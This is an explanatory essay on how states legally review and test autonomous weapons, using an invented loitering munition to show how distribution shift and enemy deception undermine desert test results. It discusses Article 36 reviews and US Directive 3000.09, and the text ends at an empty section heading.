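# Legal Review and Acquisition Testing of Weapons Whose Behaviour Varies with the Operating Environment

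## Two checks before a weapon is used, and why varying behaviour matters

Legal review and acquisition testing are the two formal checks that a state can make on a new weapon before its armed forces use it. In a legal review, the state formally determines whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In acquisition testing, a defence ministry runs a series of trials to find out whether the weapon meets its specification, whether soldiers can fight with it, and what it does to a target. Lawyers lead the legal review, and engineers and test officers run the trials. Both groups have to infer from a limited number of trials how the weapon will behave later, in places where nobody tested it.

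That inference is old, and sound for many weapons. It is harder to defend for a weapon whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data, because such a model can perform well in the conditions its developers trained and tested it in but badly in others, often with no outward sign of failure.

### Legal review

The treaty duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions with more than 170 member states. But Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. The United States and Israel review their weapons although neither belongs to the Protocol. The US government does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it.

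Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. Lawand, Coupland and Herby (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compared the six national procedures that governments had made public by then. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden gave the job to a committee, whose members could include military doctors, engineers and operational planners as well as lawyers. Australia and the United States gave it to a single senior legal officer who consults such experts. (In the United States this is the Judge Advocate General of whichever service is buying the weapon.)

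The guide advises states to begin the review at the design stage, review again as prototypes are tested, and in any case finish before signing a production or purchase contract. A state that buys a weapon abroad must conduct its own review rather than rely on the opinion of the seller or another government. A new review is also needed when the weapon is modified or when there is new evidence about how it performs.

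If the reviewers find that the law prohibits the weapon outright, development or purchase should stop. If they find it unlawful only in some circumstances, they can withhold approval until the maker changes the design, or approve it with restrictions that go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures.

A lawyer cannot reach any of these decisions from the treaty text alone. The law forbids any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and whether a given weapon fits that description is partly a question of fact. Lawand and colleagues therefore say that reviewers must weigh the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including its failure rates. They would also give reviewers the power to order further tests. Buchan adds that reviewers of AI-enabled weapons need not be engineers, but they must understand how the developers trained the system and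 what the test results mean.

### Acquisition testing

The United States publishes its testing rules in some detail. They distinguish three kinds of test.

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check that the weapon meets its specification. The decision that follows is usually an engineering one about whether to fix a fault or carry on. Under the US Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental testing strategy for certain of the largest programmes and advises the deciding official on others. The instruction also urges testers to introduce realistic conditions early, while a redesign is still affordable. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a February 2025 guidebook on developmental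 testing of AI-enabled systems.

In operational testing, a weapon's intended users operate it in realistic conditions to determine whether it is effective and suitable for its missions. A test agency separate from the weapon's developers runs the test. DoD requires a system representative of what the factory will deliver, trained operators, the threats that intelligence agencies expect, and "the full spectrum of natural and man-made environments", including extremes. Testing across that full spectrum is a very ambitious standard for a learned system.

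Live-fire testing of a munition or missile measures its lethality, which is the physical damage its warhead does to a realistic target. For a vehicle or aircraft, it measures how well the platform and its crew survive a hit. Under the U.S. Code, a munition programme cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first run from the factory, until realistic lethality testing is complete.

Major weapon programmes also undergo operational testing before the weapon is used. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan in writing and decides how many copies of the weapon to buy for testing. The contractor's employees may not take part, except in roles they would fill in combat. An assessment based only on simulation, computer modelling or programme documents does not count as operational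 testing. Afterwards, the Director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are "effective and suitable for combat".

The statute makes full production wait for this report. It does not make full production wait for a *favourable* report, and it allows for cases in which the department sends a weapon into operational use first and the report follows as soon as practicable. So a bad test result informs the officials who decide, whereas a finding of illegality, at least as Lawand and colleagues understand the duty, ends the matter. (A separate rule, DoD Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons in particular.)

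### How a learned system gets its behaviour

The example munition is an invented loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone. An operator launches it towards an area, where it circles, recognises armoured vehicles in its camera images, and dives on one and explodes, without anyone confirming the target. It is therefore an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its recogniser was trained mostly on images from open desert.

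Autonomy of this sort does not require learning. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes air defence systems that fire when an incoming object's speed and trajectory fall within set ranges, and loitering weapons that home in on radars whose radio signatures match one programmed in advance. Engineers wrote these rules, and a tester or lawyer with access can read them.

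The example munition contains a learned system, one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a model fitted to data rather than from rules written by hand. Its developers collect many images and label each one as showing an armoured vehicle or not. A training program runs the images through a model with a very large number of adjustable values, compares the model's outputs with the labels, and shifts the values slightly to reduce the errors, repeating this until the outputs are accurate enough. The developers then usually fix the values and install the model. No one writes down what an armoured vehicle looks like, so the model responds to whatever patterns happened to separate armoured vehicles from everything else in those images.

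Some of the patterns the model uses to recognise a tank will be ones a person would choose, such as a turret or a gun barrel. Others may be accidents of the setting, such as a hard-edged shadow on pale sand, a pair of track marks leading up to the object, or a large angular shape, which in an empty desert is probably military. All of these patterns work in the desert, so testing there cannot distinguish the two kinds. Over a village with hedges and barns, the shadows are broken up, the track marks are missing, and large angular objects are mostly farm machinery. The model is the same, but some of its patterns no longer reliably indicate a tank.

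This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. Buchan writes that a system trained on incomplete, limited, synthetic or biased data may behave unpredictably in new surroundings, and that this behaviour may breach the law. A simple classifier gives no warning of the shift, because it returns a label and a score for any image. A high score over the village is not necessarily as reliable as a high score over the sand.

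### Three sources of variation

The operating environment is everything around the weapon where it is used, including terrain, weather, light, clutter, civilians, friendly forces, electronic interference and enemy behaviour. The example munition's results in use can differ from its test results for three reasons, which create different problems for the two checks.

The simplest reason a weapon may behave differently in use than in testing is an unintended difference in conditions, such as a lower sun, a different season, or fighting that has moved from desert to town. Testers can in principle respond by trying the weapon in more places, but they must first guess which differences matter.

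An enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. The ICRC cites research in which small stickers on a stop sign caused the image recognition used in self-driving cars to classify it as a speed limit sign, and says users should expect such attempts constantly in war. Buchan gives the example of a school bus altered so that a system classifies it as a military transport. More trials help less with this problem, because a success rate averaged over many test conditions predicts performance in use only if the mix of future conditions does not depend on the weapon's weaknesses. A competent enemy looks for those weaknesses and creates the conditions that expose them.

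Finally, the system itself can change. Developers may retrain the recogniser on new images or fit a different camera, and some systems continue to learn after they enter service (in situ learning). The ICRC notes that most civilian applications stop training before deployment because training during use leads to more errors, and it cites a chatbot that learned from its users and soon produced extremist remarks. After any such change, the weapon in the field differs somewhat from the one that testers tried and lawyers approved. Ordinary test practice partly allows for this, since DoD has testers who reuse earlier data check whether later hardware or software changes have affected that data. But testers can do this only if they know of a specific change, and in situ learning may not provide one.

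### Reliability and predictability

A weapon can be reliable without being predictable, or the reverse. Reliability is the probability that a system performs a stated function correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in given conditions, including how it will fail.

The ICRC distinguishes between narrow predictability, which is knowing the process by which a weapon works, and broad predictability, which is knowing what will result from using it. Its example is the anti-personnel landmine. A mine may be highly reliable, detonating every time something heavy enough presses on it, and the process that triggers it is well understood. But the person who lays it cannot know who will step on it or when. All autonomous weapons lack some broad predictability because their surroundings trigger them at a time and place unknown to the user,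 and machine learning can remove narrow predictability as well.

The opposite case is a weapon that goes wrong often but in known ways. According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, anti-radiation missiles generally home on the strongest radio source within their field of search and cannot distinguish a military emitter from a civilian one. Where both are present, the missiles will sometimes hit the wrong target. Everyone concerned knows this in advance, so a commander can decline to fire them there.

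Suppose the example munition came in two versions. One regularly misses vehicles in blowing dust but otherwise behaves well. The other makes fewer mistakes overall, but nobody knows what causes them, and one of them may be striking a grain lorry. A tester who looks only at the success rate would prefer the second version, but it should worry a lawyer more. The question in a legal review is whether use would be unlawful in *some* circumstances, and nobody can write a restriction such as "not in blowing dust" without knowing which circumstances to name.

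*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues against so sharp a separation. It holds that a system hardly counts as reliable for the job if nobody can predict its behaviour, and that prediction depends on who is predicting, so reliability is a property of the weapon, its user and its setting together. Sand may jam a rifle, for example, but a trained marine clears the breech and keeps firing. This seems right about rifles, and it is a fair warning against quoting any single reliability figure. It applies less well to a recogniser, because the marine can see the sand, while an operator looking at a village has no comparable way to see that the light on a barn roof is about to cause an error. The article also compares opaque AI systems to combat assault dogs, which can be highly reliable although nobody can inspect how they decide. But a handler gets to know a particular dog over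 time, whereas the operator of a munition that destroys itself in its first attack has only the records of other copies.

### The assumption that both checks share

Both checks assume that results from a limited set of trials carry over to later use. This assumption is strongest for a device like a mechanical impact fuze, which sets off a warhead when it strikes something. The specification names a few physical quantities: temperature, impact speed, angle of impact, and perhaps vibration and time in storage. Engineers know these are the ones that matter because they can trace how the striker moves and what could stop it. The fuze responds gradually to most of them, so tests near the limits support conclusions about the range between them. For example, a fuze that works in severe cold and in severe heat will very probably work on a mild day. Fuzes made to the same drawing differ only within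 manufacturing tolerances. A user can also check beforehand whether conditions such as temperature are within the specification.

Mechanical devices perform differently in different surroundings. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that may jam more in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more still in a sandy desert. A fuze that lands in soft mud may not function at all. Testing such devices is manageable because people can list and measure the relevant conditions.

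Almost every step of this reasoning is weaker for the learned recogniser. Its input is an image, and even a small greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels consists of 307,200 numbers, with no list of the few that matter. Its response can change abruptly, as the stickers on the stop sign show, so success in two settings does not establish that it will work in the settings between them. An operator cannot check "village" or "desert" against a specification as they could an instrument reading. The ICRC goes further, saying that testers of such systems cannot try all the possible inputs and outputs, or even know what percentage of the outputs they have tried.

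The example munition's failures are also more likely to occur together than fuze failures are. Defects in well-made fuzes are scattered, so one dud is little evidence that the next fuze will fail. Every copy of the munition carries the same model, so if the barns in one village cause one copy to err, they are likely to do the same to others launched over that village.

A trial of the recogniser can still be very useful. If the munition later flies over open desert much like the test range, with the same software and against an enemy who has not disguised anything, the result may apply about as well as a fuze test's does. The result is little evidence of how the recogniser will perform over the village, and neither the tester nor the lawyer can work out from it how much worse the recogniser will do there.

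## How a legal review decides whether a weapon is lawful

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that state. So even after a lawyer reviewing the example munition has found one lawful use for it, she must look for circumstances in which using it would break the law. This search makes up most of the review, because the munition recognises tanks well over sand but badly over villages.

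The duty binds the parties to the Protocol, and some of them narrowed it when they joined. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin (2015) notes that Germany applies the Protocol's rules only to conventional weapons and that the United Kingdom exempts nuclear weapons.

The US policy of reviewing weapons dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol. Even without a treaty duty, a state has reason to review weapons, because it may not use illegal ones and so needs a way to identify them, preferably before buying them. Lawand and colleagues think this reasoning arguably extends the duty to review to every state. Buchan instead relies on the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. He takes this to require a review before a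 state fields any weapon, but regards the duty as narrower than Article 36 because it does not apply at the study stage and covers only the law of war. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful, but does not call them an obligation.

### The steps of a review

The Protocol does not prescribe a method. Boulanin and Buchan both describe roughly the sequence in the 2006 ICRC guide. In 2019, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* mentioned that an update was coming, but Buchan still uses the 2006 edition.

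The review begins with a description of the weapon and its intended use. For the example munition, the file would cover the camera, the recogniser, the warhead, the flight time, the intended targets, and how the munition damages them. It would also cover tactics, such as how large an area the munition may search, how long it may circle, and what sort of terrain the army means to launch it over. Lawand and colleagues insist on including tactics because a weapon can pass the review when soldiers use it one way and fail when they use it another.

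The lawyer then checks whether any rule prohibits the specific weapon. Treaties and customary law forbid poison, chemical and biological weapons, bullets that expand in the body, lasers designed to blind, and weapons that injure mainly by fragments an X-ray cannot detect. These rules are fairly easy to apply because each names a substance, a device or an effect. An ordinary explosive warhead with steel fragments breaks none of them. The guide's list contains no rule on autonomous weapons as such, though the ICRC (2026) has called on states to adopt binding prohibitions and restrictions on them.

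If no specific rule decides whether the weapon is lawful, the lawyer applies the general rules. One forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury. This rule protects enemy soldiers and requires the lawyer to weigh the expected wounds, deaths and lasting disabilities against the weapon's military purpose. Experts at the meeting behind the ICRC guide wanted the most rigorous scrutiny for weapons that injure in unfamiliar ways. The example munition injures by blast and fragments, which military doctors know well, and its recogniser's behaviour has little effect on this assessment.

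The recogniser matters a great deal under the rule against weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon falls under this rule if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol describes the extreme case as a weapon so imprecise that it would "inevitably cause indiscriminate damage". This is a high bar. A munition that reliably finds tanks in an empty desert does not *inevitably* cause such damage, however badly it behaves over a village, so a reviewer would struggle to condemn it outright. (A further general rule forbids widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, which a small warhead is unlikely to cause.)

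The Martens clause is a fallback that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. Lawand and colleagues say reviewers should hold a new weapon to those standards. Boulanin reports Human Rights Watch's claim that, for many people, fully autonomous weapons fail to meet them. Buchan thinks that state practice does not support using the clause this way, and treats it as an aid to interpreting other rules. The US government has likewise said that the clause does not by itself prohibit any particular weapon. An autonomous weapon with excellent test results could therefore pass or fail its review depending on which view the reviewer takes.

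The reviewer approves the weapon, approves it with restrictions, or refuses it. Buchan gives an autonomous incendiary weapon as an example of approval with restrictions. Burning people may breach the rule on unnecessary suffering but burning an empty building does not, so the reviewer should permit the weapon's use only against unoccupied structures and vehicles. US reviewers who refuse a weapon can list corrections that might lead to approval later.

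### Normal or expected use

The ICRC's commentary confines the review to a weapon's "normal or expected use". A state need not foresee every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. For example, a soldier can shoot a prisoner with a rifle, but this does not make rifles unlawful. Lawand and colleagues adopt the same standard.

Limiting the review to normal use works well for misuse, where a person turns a sound weapon on the wrong target. But the example munition can hit the wrong target even when nobody misuses it. An operator might follow the manual and launch it against a reported tank column near a village, and it might dive on a combine harvester. Whether the reviewer should have considered this case depends on whether use near a village counts as normal use.

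"Normal" could mean the conditions in which the maker tested the weapon, but then a maker could secure approval by testing only in easy places. It could mean the commonest conditions, but then errors in rarer ones would drop out of the review even if those errors killed the most civilians. Averaging does not help much either. Suppose, with invented figures, that the munition strikes something other than an armoured vehicle in 1% of its attacks over desert and 12% of its attacks over farmland. If planners expect nine attacks in ten to take place over desert, the overall rate of wrong strikes is

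0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%.

If the war moves and half the attacks take place over farmland, the rate becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 12% = 6.5%.

The munition is the same in both cases, and neither average describes what happens over a farm.

Any single environment would be hard to defend as the normal one. Boulanin writes that the reviewing state must consider the environment in which it intends to use the weapon, and that a weapon may be lawful in one context and unlawful in another. If so, every environment in the army's plans is an expected one and needs its own finding. The treaty's words "in some or all circumstances" also suggest that one representative environment is not enough. Enemy deception belongs in the review for the same reason, since an army that plans to attack tanks has to expect their crews to disguise them.

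This reading gives whoever writes the plans a good deal of power. A ministry that wants a quick approval can describe the munition as a desert weapon and omit its use near villages from the file. Germany has a partial safeguard, according to Boulanin's 2015 description of its procedure. It introduces a weapon only if the weapon can be used lawfully in a broad enough range of meaningful operational scenarios. A munition that is lawful only over empty desert might well fail that test in an army that expects to fight in Europe.

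Plans are also less informative for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle. The ICRC points out that an autonomous weapon strikes when inputs from its surroundings match a generalised target profile, so the user cannot determine in advance whom or what it will hit. A planner can specify an area and a time but may not know whether farm machinery will be there when the munition arrives.

### What test results tell the lawyer

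Reviewers use test results mainly to apply the rule on indiscriminate weapons. Lawand and colleagues list accuracy, failure rates, the area a weapon covers, and whether its effects can be controlled in time and space, including any danger to civilians after its military purpose is over. For automated weapons, Boulanin adds that testers should find out whether trained operators can understand the system, whether it gives them feedback they can trace, and whether they can override or switch off its functions. Testers should also find out what would happen after a malfunction or cyber-attack.

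In a 2012 article on the legal and engineering issues in weapon reviews, Backstrom and Henderson caution lawyers that quantifying reliability "is not a 'yes' or 'no' proposition" (quoted in Boulanin). No single pass/fail test can establish it, and any figure comes with statistical confidence bounds. If the example munition identifies its target correctly in 98 of 100 independent trials, for instance, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 93% to nearly 100%. That interval accounts only for chance variation under the conditions of those trials, not for a move from desert to farmland, which could matter far more. A lawyer who receives the figure "98%" therefore has to ask how many trials produced it and where they took place.

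No treaty sets a minimum success rate. Boulanin imagines test results in which a weapon recognises a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 per cent of the time, and concludes that reviewers must decide case by case what rate is acceptable, according to the use, the target, the effect and the environment. In a 2019 blog post, the ICRC likewise called the minimum level of predictability and reliability a crucial question with no clear legal answer.

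Reviewers can compare the weapon with those already in service instead of relying on a number. Boulanin's checklist includes how far automation improves compliance with the rules on attacks compared with existing weapons, and US lawyers can work from earlier reviews of similar weapons. The comparison helps reviewers interpret the error rate, but it can mislead them. An artillery shell that misses usually lands near a point that a person chose. When the recogniser makes an error, the munition may accurately strike an object that nobody chose, perhaps several kilometres from the nearest tank. Two weapons with the same rate of wrong strikes can therefore endanger different people, and a commander who knows how to allow for the shell's errors may be unable to allow for the munition's.

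Buchan thinks reviewers should ask for an explanation of how a system works as well as its success rate. Even if a neural network has an excellent record of telling soldiers from civilians, he argues, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement" without a sound technical account of how it does so. He puts the burden on technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit it to defensive use or to stable and predictable environments, require direct human control throughout, or reject it.

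Taken literally, this standard is severe, because developers often cannot explain why a neural network produced a particular output. It is useful in practice because it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapon. If nobody has tested the munition over farmland, the lack of evidence counts against permission to use it there.

Lawyers rarely produce the evidence, and some of those who do want the weapon approved. In Sweden the authority that requests the review supplies the documents and must ensure that the relevant tests have been done. The reviewers can ask for more if the results fall short of scientific standards or are hard to interpret. British and German reviewers can look beyond what the manufacturer provides, and US officials often attend the tests in person. Boulanin considers the cost of all this perhaps the most fundamental obstacle. He suggests that a state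 could let the manufacturer run the tests under agreed conditions, or use computer simulation. A state that buys a finished weapon abroad may lack the money and expertise to repeat the seller's trials in its own terrain.

### The reviewer and the commander

An attack with an approved weapon can still be unlawful. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their fire only at military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm.

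Commanders normally apply these three rules on the spot, because the outcome depends heavily on facts that only they have. In Buchan's example, a soldier who fires blindly into a wood because she hears rustling has probably attacked indiscriminately. If she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from that wood, she probably has not. The rifle is the same in both cases, so a reviewer could not have determined from the rifle whether the attack would be indiscriminate. For an ordinary weapon, the reviewer need only establish that it is *capable* of lawful use in foreseeable situations.

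The commander using the example munition chooses a search area and a launch time, and the recogniser's output then determines which object the warhead hits. Lawyers disagree about whether this moves part of the commander's task into the review. Boulanin comes close to saying it does when he writes that the person holding a rifle determines whether its target is lawful, whereas lawful use of an automated weapon depends primarily on whether the system itself complies with the rules of targeting. Reviewers should therefore examine whether an autonomous weapon can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, which they would not ask of a rifle.

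According to the ICRC, the rules on attacks are addressed to people, who must obey them. The reviewer must therefore establish whether the weapon and its method of use leave the operator or commander able to make the judgements the law requires. If they do not, the reviewer may have to refuse the weapon or impose limits that restore enough human control. On this view, a weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by nature.

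Buchan leaves the judgement with commanders and wants the review to help them make it. He imagines an uncrewed vehicle whose machine gun proves accurate in tests at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurate at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for the commander to consult before deciding whether to send the vehicle out.

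Much of the disagreement eases if the facts are separated from the value judgement. Whether the recogniser can tell a tank from a harvester is a question of fact that must be answered before launch, because nobody will check the target afterwards. A commander in the field cannot run the trials, so she depends on the reviewer and the testers for the answer. But she must judge for herself whether the danger to a particular village is excessive given what destroying that tank column would achieve, since no trial measures this. In 2015 Boulanin wrote that no existing weapon could weigh military advantage against civilian harm, and that it was debatable whether one ever would.

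But the commander's judgement then depends on how accurate and complete her information is. Buchan's checklist works because a commander can find out about rain and rough ground before she sends the vehicle out. If the recogniser fails when low sun catches a certain kind of metal roof, and nobody has discovered this, the problem will not be on any checklist. However carefully she weighs the expected civilian harm, she will be using an error rate that was measured in the desert and does not account for this failure.

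### Software that only recommends targets

Some military software identifies targets but leaves the attack to people. Such software needs a legal review if it counts as a weapon, or as a means or method of warfare.

A weapon system includes the parts that are integral to an attack. Buchan places the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, in this category because an unbroken chain runs from detecting an incoming rocket to firing at it. A "means" of warfare is broader and also covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Under this definition, software that supplies information for targeting needs a review, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not. A "method" is the general way a force uses its weapons, such as bombing from high altitude or sending drones in swarms.

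Buchan applies these definitions to three Israeli systems that journalists and human rights researchers have described. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel marks buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. According to those accounts, human analysts vet suggestions from Lavender and Gospel, and officers decide whom or what to attack. Buchan still classes all three as means of warfare, because they help people identify the enemy and so directly affect Israel's capacity to attack.

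The ICRC reaches a similar result for slightly different reasons. It holds that decision-support software needs a review if it forms part of a weapon system or of the way a force uses that system. US practice is narrower. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 Army regulation that Buchan cites limits a weapon system to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". If an army moved the recogniser from the example munition to a planning tool that marks armoured vehicles on an officer's map, Buchan would require a review of the tool. The wording of the Army regulation might exclude it, even though the software would mistake the same harvesters for tanks in either role.

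The officer might catch those mistakes, which is the best reason for treating the planning tool more leniently, but how often she would do so also needs testing. Boulanin describes "automation bias", the tendency of operators to accept a computer's answer as correct and stop looking for contrary information. If officers approve nearly everything on the map within seconds, their presence reduces the error rate very little. A review of such a tool should include trials with real users working at realistic speed, since tests of the software alone would not measure how well the officers check it.

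### How states carry out reviews

Counting the states that conduct reviews is difficult because states are not required to publish their reviews. Other parties to the Protocol may ask a state about its procedure but have no right to see its findings. In 2015 Boulanin put the number of states with a known review mechanism at 12 to 15 of the 174 parties. The 2019 estimate was fewer than 20, while according to the ICRC more than 100 states had developed or acquired weapons in the previous year. Some states may conduct reviews without saying so. Boulanin suggests that others may not know about the duty, may lack the money or the lawyers, or may trust the country that sold them the weapon to have checked it.

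The known review procedures differ most in how binding their findings are. These details are from Boulanin's 2015 survey, and some may have changed since. Sweden's committee is independent of the government and handled two or three reviews a year. Its decisions are advisory, and an authority that disagrees with one can appeal to the government. Germany's steering group also issues recommendations. In Switzerland, by contrast, the ministry cannot make a final decision to buy a weapon without confirmation that it complies with international law. The United States requires one review before formal development begins and another before it awards the first production contract.

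In Britain, military lawyers write the advice, but the experts they consulted must confirm that its information is correct before anyone signs it, and a second lawyer then reviews it. The experts' check could be especially useful for learned systems, because an engineer can object if a lawyer has turned "98% in the desert trials" into "98% accurate".

Very little of the resulting paperwork becomes public. US reviews are classified because they contain military secrets and manufacturers' data, although a foreign buyer may receive some of the information. Swedish law lets people request documents that are not classified. Australia published a guide to its procedure in 2024. Buchan accepts that states have legitimate security reasons for secrecy, but says it leads to uneven rigour and doubts about whether some states perform reviews at all. Secrecy also prevents reviewers from learning from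 one another, so a lawyer deciding what error rate to accept for a learned recogniser cannot look up what counterparts in other countries accepted.

### Whether reviews are enough

The case for relying on reviews is that the law of war already applies to every weapon, including those invented after states wrote it. A reviewer can examine a particular weapon's test results and intended use, then restrict or refuse it. A general ban would prohibit a munition that attacks tanks in an empty desert along with one that attacks people in a city. Boulanin reports the view that fully autonomous weapons do not necessarily violate humanitarian norms and that states should assess them case by case.

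Critics answer that this describes a good review, but most states have no known procedure for conducting any review at all. Article 36 reviews are national, with no international oversight or agreed standard, so two states could test the same munition, get the same results and reach opposite conclusions, and neither would have to explain its decision. Defenders can fairly reply that these are failures to comply with Article 36 rather than defects in the idea of review, and that states which ignore one treaty duty might ignore a new one too. That reply is stronger on the missing procedures than on the missing standard, because even if every party reviewed its weapons, they would still have no common figure for acceptable error.

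The ICRC makes the more basic objection that reviews, though valuable as a safety net, cannot replace internationally agreed limits on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. Article 36 requires the reviewer to determine whether a weapon's use would be unlawful in some circumstances, and the ICRC argues that this is impossible if nobody can predict how the weapon will perform in the field. A weapon that keeps learning after approval makes the problem worse. Buchan would answer that a reviewer who cannot tell should restrict or refuse the weapon. This is sound in principle but difficult for an official who works in secret, often inside the ministry that wants the weapon, and whose advice in some countries is not binding.

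New treaty limits would take some of that pressure off the individual reviewer. A rule against using autonomous weapons in towns, for example, would apply regardless of the test results. A rule against *unpredictable* weapons would help her less, because she would still have to decide from the same desert trials whether the example munition was predictable enough.

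## How governments test and approve autonomous weapons

A reviewer can rely only on desert trials if nobody arranged trials elsewhere. The United States publishes more than most governments about who arranges trials and who must approve an autonomous weapon before it reaches soldiers. Its main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version.

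The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. For the example munition, it leaves it to the officials who review the weapon to decide whether choosing the search area and launch time is enough judgement.

### The standard for testing

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing must give the same confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, and that it will break off or ask the operator for instructions if it cannot. It must also show with sufficient confidence that the weapon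 is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

To behave "as anticipated", a weapon must be predictable as well as reliable. If the example munition makes only two errors in 100 attacks but the testers expected neither, it has not behaved as anticipated, and they should be less confident about how it will behave in the next location.

An adaptive enemy also makes testing harder. A trial against a fixed set of decoys measures performance only against those decoys. To imitate an adaptive enemy, testers need a team that watches the results and changes the decoys between trials, so the weapon's success rate depends partly on how clever that team is.

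The directive sets no minimum success rate. It says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and that this does not require a weapon so cautious that it never attacks. It lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy among the department's research and development priorities, which suggests that officials in 2023 thought these thresholds still had to be developed.

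For weapons that use AI, testers must verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If the requirements for the example munition mentioned only desert, its recogniser could meet this standard without ever being tested on a barn. The requirement to test in realistic operational environments could prevent this, but only if someone insists that those environments include villages.

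### The example munition's route to the field

A US programme first chooses an acquisition pathway, a set of rules for buying a particular kind of system. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes four pathways that matter for weapons testing: major capability acquisition, the middle tier (for faster prototyping and fielding), urgent capability acquisition and software acquisition. A small, cheap munition might well take the middle tier. The directive requires rigorous testing on every pathway, including the faster ones.

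The programme then writes a test strategy, which sets out the planned tests, their conditions, and what evidence will count. DoD Manual 5000.101 adds rules on test data. The strategy is probably the most important document for assessing the munition's behaviour over farmland, because if it omits farmland, officials at later stages may receive no test results from there.

Before formal development begins, three senior officials review the proposal: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They mostly examine the design and the plans. They check that the munition is expected to stay within its intended area, that the design accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. The test plans must be rigorous enough given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.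 If an official asks at this point whether the munition can tell combine harvesters from targets, the developers can still collect images of harvesters fairly cheaply.

Developmental and operational testing then proceed much as for other weapons, except that testers must also analyse unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new input data. Quick reprogramming would let engineers correct the munition's mistake about barns, although the corrected recogniser might make new mistakes.

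Senior officials review the weapon a second time before it is fielded. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the other two officials remain. They verify that the legal review is complete, that operators have the training to understand the system's limits, and that someone will monitor changes in the operating environment. They must also verify that testing *assessed* reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions. That wording requires a measurement but sets no minimum result, so the three officials decide whether the weapon performs well enough.

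A munition that soldiers take into operations needs this second review even if the programme calls it a prototype. The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, and its definition includes such prototypes.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects. So are similar weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

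The exemption most relevant to the example munition is for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. If an operator sends the munition to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley, it is an autonomous weapon. If she selects six tanks at a crossroads, and her tactics make it likely that the camera will see only those tanks when it starts searching, the same hardware may count as semi-autonomous. A munition designed for both uses needs the senior review.

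It makes sense to treat the two uses differently, because a harvester is far less likely to come into view on a short flight to a known formation. But if one is parked at the crossroads, the recogniser may make the same mistake, and the senior officials who would have asked about that mistake in the other use might never hear of it.

Software that only marks armoured vehicles on an officer's map would probably fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems.

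The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's testing requirements, so a munition exempted from the review would still have to undergo realistic trials, but officials from outside the programme would not meet to ask what those trials left out.

### The order to rewrite the directive

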